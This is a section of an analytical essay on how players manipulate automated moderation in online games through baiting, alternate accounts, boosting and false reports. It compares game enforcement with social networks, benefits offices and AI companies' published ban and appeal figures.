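A player can also use enforcement against someone by provoking them until they break a rule. Forza Support's *Forza Code of Conduct* describes video evidence in which one driver may have frustrated another for an entire race before the second rammed him in return. It tells players "Do not fall for this trap!" and advises them to report the driver who provoked them instead.

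There is only anecdotal evidence that players deliberately bait others into using forbidden words, and in any one match an attempt would usually fail. In the research on Call of Duty voice chat, even a team made up entirely of abusive players raised a person's chance of abusive speech by less than eight percentage points. When baiting does work, checking the evidence offers the victim little protection, because they really did commit the offence. Moderators have to see what came before it, as Forza's moderators say they do by watching the whole video.

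### Returning after a ban

A ban applies to an account, and the person behind it can often get another. In the post that Twogpedia reprints, Leung-Harrison wrote that permanently banned League of Legends players switch to alternate accounts, buy new ones or take over those of friends who no longer play. Bought accounts appeal to players because a new League account must gain levels before it can enter ranked matches. Sellers often have a program, or bot, play those early matches. Riot Games forbids such accounts.

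The time it takes to replace an account limits how much a ban can deter. Suppose a new account takes 20 hours to level and the operator catches one offence in ten. The offender then loses an average of two hours per offence. If the offender can buy an equivalent account with an hour's wages, the average loss falls to six minutes of work.

Riot raised the cost of replacing an account. Its anti-cheat software, Vanguard, has run on League players' computers since 2024, and Riot says it has become much better at detecting shared, sold and botted accounts. Leung-Harrison wrote in May 2025 that the supply of accounts for sale kept shrinking. Riot gave no prices or quantities, so it is unclear how much more a replacement costs.

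The second change came in 2026, when Riot began suspending a penalised player's other accounts too, an average of 1.3 per penalty. Before that, many offenders could evidently switch to a spare account. A few people with ten accounts each could make up much of that average. Linking accounts does not stop a penalised player from borrowing a friend's account that Riot cannot connect to them. If Riot does connect it, by mistake or because of the loan, the friend may lose it.

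Riot was also testing a new rating system, TrueSkill 2, which places highly skilled players in suitable matches after about five games, roughly three times faster than the old one. This spares beginners most of the matches they would have played against a returning expert. But it makes returning easier, because the expert spends less time in one-sided games before facing their usual opponents again.

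### Paying for a better record and doing the minimum

Boosters who raise a customer's rank by playing on their account could also raise the customer's conduct score. A hired player who won 80% of matches could clear Dota 2's five-win low-priority penalty in about six matches, and the offender would serve none of it. The number of people who pay for this is unknown. Riot's measures against boosting would also work against paying to raise a conduct score, because both involve a stranger playing on the account.

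Other players stay in a match and do just enough to avoid an inactivity penalty. Some do so because they think the match is already lost. At the time of Blackburn and Kwak's study, a League team could surrender only after 20 minutes and with four votes in favour. The researchers describe players who lost that vote, regarded the rest of the match as a waste of time, and left or fed the enemy. A penalty for leaving gives such players a reason to stay without trying. Fewer players are then recorded as leaving, but their teammates may be little better off. Riot partly addresses this by counting running around in one's base as being AFK, but someone still has to decide how much effort is enough.

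### Why signals wear out

A detector is useful because guilty players trigger it much more often than innocent ones. Malicious reporting makes innocent players trigger it more often, and evasion makes guilty players trigger it less often. The table uses the hypothetical detector from the discussion of wrongful bans. It judges a million player-matches, 5,000 of them with sabotage. At first it catches 60% of the sabotage and wrongly flags 0.05% of the other player-matches.

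| What players do | Correct bans | Wrongful bans | Share of bans that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not react to the detector | 3,000 | 498 | 14% |
| Half of the saboteurs it used to catch learn to avoid it | 1,500 | 498 | 25% |
| Malicious reports double the wrongful flags | 3,000 | 995 | 25% |
| Both | 1,500 | 995 | 40% |

In the second row, no additional innocent players are banned, but a banned player is much more likely to be innocent. If customer service keeps handling appeals as it did before, a larger share of the appeals it dismisses will be justified.

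Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Jurors who always voted to punish for points and players who alter the spelling of slurs were both adapting to the signal the system used. This effect is hard to measure before launch. Riot tested its sabotage detector on live matches without penalising anyone, which protected innocent players but meant that nobody yet had a reason to change their behaviour. Valve's cheating detector likewise worked best in a mode where Valve had not announced it, until cheaters adapted.

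### What the defences cost honest players

Operators can discount reports from players who have filed false ones, or punish those players. Forza Support says it flags their later reports as unreliable and may penalise their accounts. PlayStation's *Staying safe on PSN* (2018) warned that someone who repeatedly reports another player without cause could be punished. These measures work well against one player who keeps filing false reports, but less well against a booster whose dozens of accounts each have a clean record.

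Giving new accounts less weight would reduce this problem, but it would also discount reports from honest newcomers. Most witnesses already stay silent, and threatening reporters may discourage more of them from reporting. A player who suspects sabotage but cannot be sure may decide that reporting is not worth the risk.

Independent evidence is the best defence against false reports. Anyone who read the chat log would have cleared Asmongold in seconds, but reading logs takes staff time. In the thread *Receiving Behavior Warnings*, an apparent Blizzard employee recalled that waits for help had eventually reached six weeks for tickets and more than 90 minutes on the phone. Playground can have people review everything because it received 14,000 reports in a month. Riot cannot do the same, because it was receiving 240 million a month in 2021.

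Having software check chat logs first would remove much of this burden. Independent evidence of sabotage is itself uncertain, and an operator that demands a lot of it leaves honest victims playing with saboteurs for longer. Blizzard's temporary mute is a compromise that stops a spammer quickly and leaves mistakes to be corrected later, but a player can be muted repeatedly without a break. Blizzard could exempt players from automatic mutes for a few days after a game master clears them, though a spammer who had fooled the game master could then advertise freely for those days.

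Players find it harder to manipulate an enforcement system when they do not know which signals it uses. The apparent Blizzard employee declined to explain how the systems work because "folks have a tendency to try to game them", and Forza Support withholds the formula for creators' ranks for the same reason. But secrecy about penalties also allows rumours to spread, and players who believe that ten reports cause a ban have a reason to organise ten reports. An operator can safely say that the number of reports does not decide a case, as Playground did, provided that this is true.

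The Forza dispute also shows how disclosure can improve the rules. In October, Playground posted detailed criteria on Chinese social media and soon deleted them. Kaneko (2026), in *Forza Horizon 6 devs explain moderation criteria following itasha ban controversy*, reported that the post cited "glassy eyes" and "parted lips" as problems and angered players further. The November statement was similar but clearer, according to V (2026), in *A swimsuit or flirtatious eyes aren't automatically a violation*. It said an open mouth or a swimsuit would not break the rules by itself, and that moderators consider the whole image. Publishing these criteria hardly helps anyone evade enforcement, since a moderator looks at the same picture either way. Secrecy is easier to justify for the thresholds in a sabotage detector.

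Requiring players to spend time or money on each new account is the main defence against people who return after a ban, and it also makes it harder to collect accounts for false reporting. Genuine newcomers have to meet the same requirement. If one new account in twenty belongs to a returning offender, a 20-hour play requirement takes 380 hours from newcomers for every 20 it takes from an offender. The burden is smaller than it sounds, because newcomers spend those hours learning the game, while experienced players repeat what they already know. An entry fee would not have this advantage.

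A minimum number of hours played deters offenders only if they cannot buy accounts levelled by bots, so Riot needs something like Vanguard to enforce it. But Vanguard requires honest players to install software with deep access to their computers, and it stopped people from playing League on Linux. Linking accounts spares newcomers these problems and mainly affects people Riot has already penalised, though some of them were wrongly banned.

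## How far the evidence from games applies to other automated judgement

Game operators can respond to manipulation by changing their software, their rules or the cost of a new account. Social networks, AI companies that police how people use their models, and public authorities, such as a benefits office looking for fraudulent claims, also use software to judge people, but they often have less freedom to make such changes. Where automated judgement is easier in games, a failure there will probably recur elsewhere, but a success may not.

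Samantha Bradshaw and Dean Jackson's *Trust, Play, and Platforms* (2026), a report commissioned by New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes the fullest case for learning from games. It describes each online game as something like a laboratory for moderation. Games vastly outnumber social networks and differ widely. Players can also switch games more easily than people can leave a social network, which gives companies a reason to prevent bad behaviour by design. Both industries combine written rules, classifiers and human reviewers. A task force of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reached a similar view in 2023. But game operators have published few results that anyone could check, which limits what outsiders can learn from them.

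Bradshaw and Jackson also point out differences that limit the comparison. In the table, "easier" means that in games it is easier to judge people well, or to check those judgements from outside.

| Feature of games | Compared with a social network | Compared with an AI company | Compared with a benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers record nearly everything | Similar for chat, harder for sabotage | Easier | Easier |
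| Operators see the same people daily | Similar | Similar for regular users | Easier |
| Operators can run experiments | Similar | Similar | Easier |
| Most penalties are mild | Slightly easier | Easier | Much easier |
| Operators write their own rules | Similar | Similar | Easier |
| Accounts are pseudonymous | Similar | Similar, or harder where users pay | Harder |
| Operators choose what to publish | Harder | Similar | Harder |

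### What operators can observe

A complete record of what people did may still not show what they intended. In 2004 a glitch in the online world Star Wars Galaxies let players counterfeit its currency, which then passed from player to player. Moderators could see who held the fake money but not who had knowingly made it, so they banned everyone who had any. When friends of the banned players protested in the game's spaceports, the moderators teleported them into outer space. Bradshaw and Jackson write that such failures killed the game, which is too strong, since it stayed open until 2011. A benefits office also struggles to judge intent, and its record is much thinner because it did not witness the events.

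On a social network the offence is usually the post itself, so a reviewer can examine all of it, as with abusive chat in a game. But everyone in a match experiences misconduct at the same moment, so deleting it afterwards helps little. Bradshaw and Jackson suggest that this is why games companies act mainly against accounts and social networks mainly against content. Wrongly deleting a post harms its author much less than wrongly suspending their account. Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed in the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Many of those mistakes probably did less harm than a mistaken ban from a game.

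An AI company can store every word of a conversation, but any harm usually happens elsewhere, whereas sabotage in a game takes place on the operator's own server. Someone who asks how to open a lock may be a burglar or may have lost a key. Judging a user's purpose from a conversation is therefore at least as hard as telling inting from bad play, even for a much more capable model than the ones that count deaths.

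### Seeing the same people, and testing on them

Riot can let some saboteurs go because its software might have ten more chances within a week to catch one who plays regularly. An office that reviews each claim once a year would need ten years to get as many chances. The office therefore has a stronger reason than Riot to act on weak evidence, but it would wrongly accuse more people if it did.

Operators of games, social networks and AI services can assign penalties at random to learn what works. Roblox did so with about 774,000 people in two months. But a benefits office would struggle to explain to claimants why it had chosen the length of their payment suspensions at random.

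Companies that could run such trials often don't, which leaves researchers to rely on observation. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined 11.8 million content removals on Reddit between 2021 and 2025, affecting 9.3 million users. They compared removals explained by bots, by accounts shared by a community's moderators, and by moderators' personal accounts. They used each user's posting before and after a removal to calculate scores between 0 and 1 for three reactions. Withdrawal meant posting far less, resistance meant having an unusually large share of later posts removed, and compliance meant doing neither.

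| Bots compared with | Difference in compliance | Difference in withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared moderator accounts | +0.078 | −0.085 |
| Personal accounts | +0.045 | −0.072 |

Differences in resistance were negligible. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people see a bot's decision as applying a rule and a moderator's as a personal judgement. Shared accounts may have driven away the most users because no identifiable person seemed responsible for the decision.

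The bots had easier work, however. About 55% of their removals concerned the account's eligibility, for instance because it was too new or had too few of the points that Reddit users award one another. For the two kinds of moderator account, the share was below 20%. Someone whose account is too new only needs to wait, without changing their behaviour. The bots' advantage appeared in every category of violation and was larger for harmful or illegal content than for formatting mistakes, so the mix of cases does not explain all of it. But within each category, moderators may have handled the more contentious cases. The study also identified bots by the presence of "bot" or "auto" in their usernames, which will have misclassified some.

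Nobody has published a comparable study of players. The Reddit results give some support to Riot's replacement of its jury with software, because they suggest that people do not reject a decision merely because a program made it. They do not show whether the decisions were right, since a user who went on posting as before after a bot deleted their harmless post would count as compliant.

The study also bears on Riot's claim that explaining a penalty reduces repeat offences. Messages that gave reasons were associated with less resistance, while longer and more elaborate ones were associated with more, especially after serious violations. If players respond the same way, an operator should keep its notice short and attach the evidence. The study's design cannot establish causes, and Reddit's unusually visible moderation may limit how far the results apply elsewhere.

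### When a mistake costs more

The chat service Discord shows what can happen when a mistaken flag leads straight to a ban. In July 2026 it admitted that its safety systems had wrongly banned about 8,200 accounts since May and another 200 over a single weekend. According to the company's statement, reproduced in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts* (donn, 2026), software compares uploaded material with known harmful material and flags close matches, including some false ones. A member of staff then reviews each match, and in the meantime the software should only pause the user's uploads. A bug made it ban the account instead, and kept the ban in place even after staff cleared the user.

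Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, put the earlier group at about 8,000, as quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026). He said the weekend's bans were over images resembling grids, while the earlier ones were over other harmless images. One banned user said a screenshot from the game Minecraft had led Discord to accuse them of posting child sexual abuse material (Dellinger, 2026, *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*).

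The 200 users whose images looked alike drew public attention within days, while about 8,000 others with less in common had been losing their accounts since May. Wrongful bans in games also come to light sooner when the affected players have something in common. Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026), so the bug hit roughly one in 24,000. An operator could call that an excellent error rate, but it would be no comfort to the people affected. Human review did not protect them, because the reviewers' verdicts never reached the part of the system that imposed the bans. Comparing the users staff had cleared with the list of banned accounts would have exposed the fault, which tests of the matching software would have missed. Windows Central also reports that a note attached to Discord's post on X disputes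 the company's claim to have restored everyone.

A false match can also have consequences outside the service. AI companies report suspected child abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. Describing its practices in 2024, OpenAI said that a human moderator reviewed suspected images before it reported them. If that review failed, an innocent user could face a police inquiry, which is far worse than losing a League of Legends account. Public authorities can do comparable harm by wrongly stopping someone's benefits, and the person cannot get those benefits elsewhere. Players' tolerance of occasional mistaken penalties is therefore a poor guide to what error rate would be acceptable in these settings.

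### What AI companies report about bans

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes how many accounts it bans and how many of those bans it reverses on appeal. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) with its figures for earlier periods. The last two columns are calculated from the published totals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
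|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. New detectors may have made more mistakes, or reviewers may have become more thorough or more lenient. Anthropic does not break the bans down by reason, and not all of them are for harmful use. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists breaches of its terms of service and accounts opened from unsupported locations as reasons for a ban.

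Anthropic reversed 0.37% of its bans in early 2026, close to the 0.4% of penalties that EA reversed in 2025. The similarity is misleading because a reversal rate depends on who appeals and how carefully reviewers look. EA received about 19 appeals for every 100 penalties, more than five times Anthropic's rate. One possible reason is that many of the accounts Anthropic bans belong to people who open them in bulk and never appeal. If nine in ten were of that kind, the other 1.14 million account holders would have filed nearly all the appeals, about 35 for every 100 of their bans, and Anthropic would have reversed 3.7% of those bans, ten times the overall rate.

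OpenAI's main transparency page gives no total for bans or appeals. It links to EU figures, but according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, these cover only European users and count warnings as suspensions, so they cannot be compared with Anthropic's worldwide bans.

In 2024, OpenAI's procedure resembled a game's penalty ladder. An automated system tracked each account's violations and sent warnings, and repeated misuse could lead to the loss of the account. People typically reviewed the individual violations, and a person reviewed any appeal. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) is less definite, stating that staff "may review" flagged content and that the company "may reassess" a decision. Like players, users of OpenAI's forum have complained about unexplained refusals. In *Account Deactivated*, a user called rvarella mentioned having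 read that a bug was closing accounts while OpenAI rejected the appeals. The reply, apparently from support staff, acknowledged "a known issue" that had wrongly deactivated some accounts, but did not say how many.

For someone who works with an AI every day, losing the account may be worse than losing a game account. Anthropic softens the loss by letting people it has banned for breaking its usage policy log in to export their data, whereas a permanently banned League player cannot take anything from the account.

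### Rules, identities and disclosure

Riot sets its own rules, so it could decide that trying to win was no defence for AdellaideSkyhart, who had ignored the rest of the team. Social networks and AI companies can also set their own rules. A benefits office applies rules that legislators wrote, and a claimant can argue in court that it misread them. A company's freedom makes enforcement easier, but it also means that players' acceptance of a company's rules is poor evidence that people would accept automated decisions about their legal rights. Whoever writes the rules, even an accurate system can flag many innocent people when offences are rare.

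Rules are harder to enforce in games than in a benefits office because players use pseudonymous accounts. A benefits office knows whom it is judging and can prevent most people from returning under another name, so penalties that fail to deter players with spare accounts might work better there. But a wrongly accused claimant cannot start again under a new name. AI companies are in between, because payment details help them recognise some of their customers.

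Bans can also move a problem to another service. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Twitter banned 70,000 accounts and misinformation on the site declined. Many of the banned users moved to Gab, a smaller network, where they became more active and more toxic. Bradshaw and Jackson cite this in favour of rehabilitation, which they say professionals in both industries broadly prefer. The people who moved to Gab were probably the most committed, so the case is weaker evidence about ordinary offenders. Discord had earlier introduced a warning system that also aimed at rehabilitation. Its policy director, Savannah Badalich, said in Platformer's *Inside Discord's reform movement for banned users* that the company wanted to give people who had "had a bad day" a chance to change. Riot's belief that most offenders usually behave well has thus found support outside games, but so far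 only as an aim, with no figures on repeat offences to back it.

Bradshaw and Jackson think other platforms can learn from games to look at patterns of behaviour and their effects on a community, not only at single posts. They also recommend involving users in enforcement, as the space game EVE Online does through an elected council of players. They want games companies, in turn, to learn openness from social networks. A working group they cite is drafting guidelines under which companies would publish user reports by type of harm, enforcement actions, and the size and structure of their moderation teams. Companies could publish all of this without revealing how many innocent people they penalise.

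The legal scholar Daphne Keller, a former lawyer at Google, has warned that regulated companies manage what they have to measure and neglect harder problems. Bradshaw and Jackson apply the warning to games, where easily counted figures could displace community management that works but is hard to quantify. For example, an operator judged by its number of bans would have little reason to prevent offences.

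In May 2026, no games company was subject to the strictest European rules. In August, the European Commission brought Roblox, ChatGPT and Reddit under them (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). All three services have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and they got four months to meet further duties, including assessing the risks they pose to minors and to fundamental rights, according to the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). The Act also lets researchers apply for data from services of this size, so from about the end of 2026 they may be able to request evidence from a game platform, a social network and an AI company under the same law. However, the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, so it is uncertain whether researchers could obtain data on bans that stem from private conversations.
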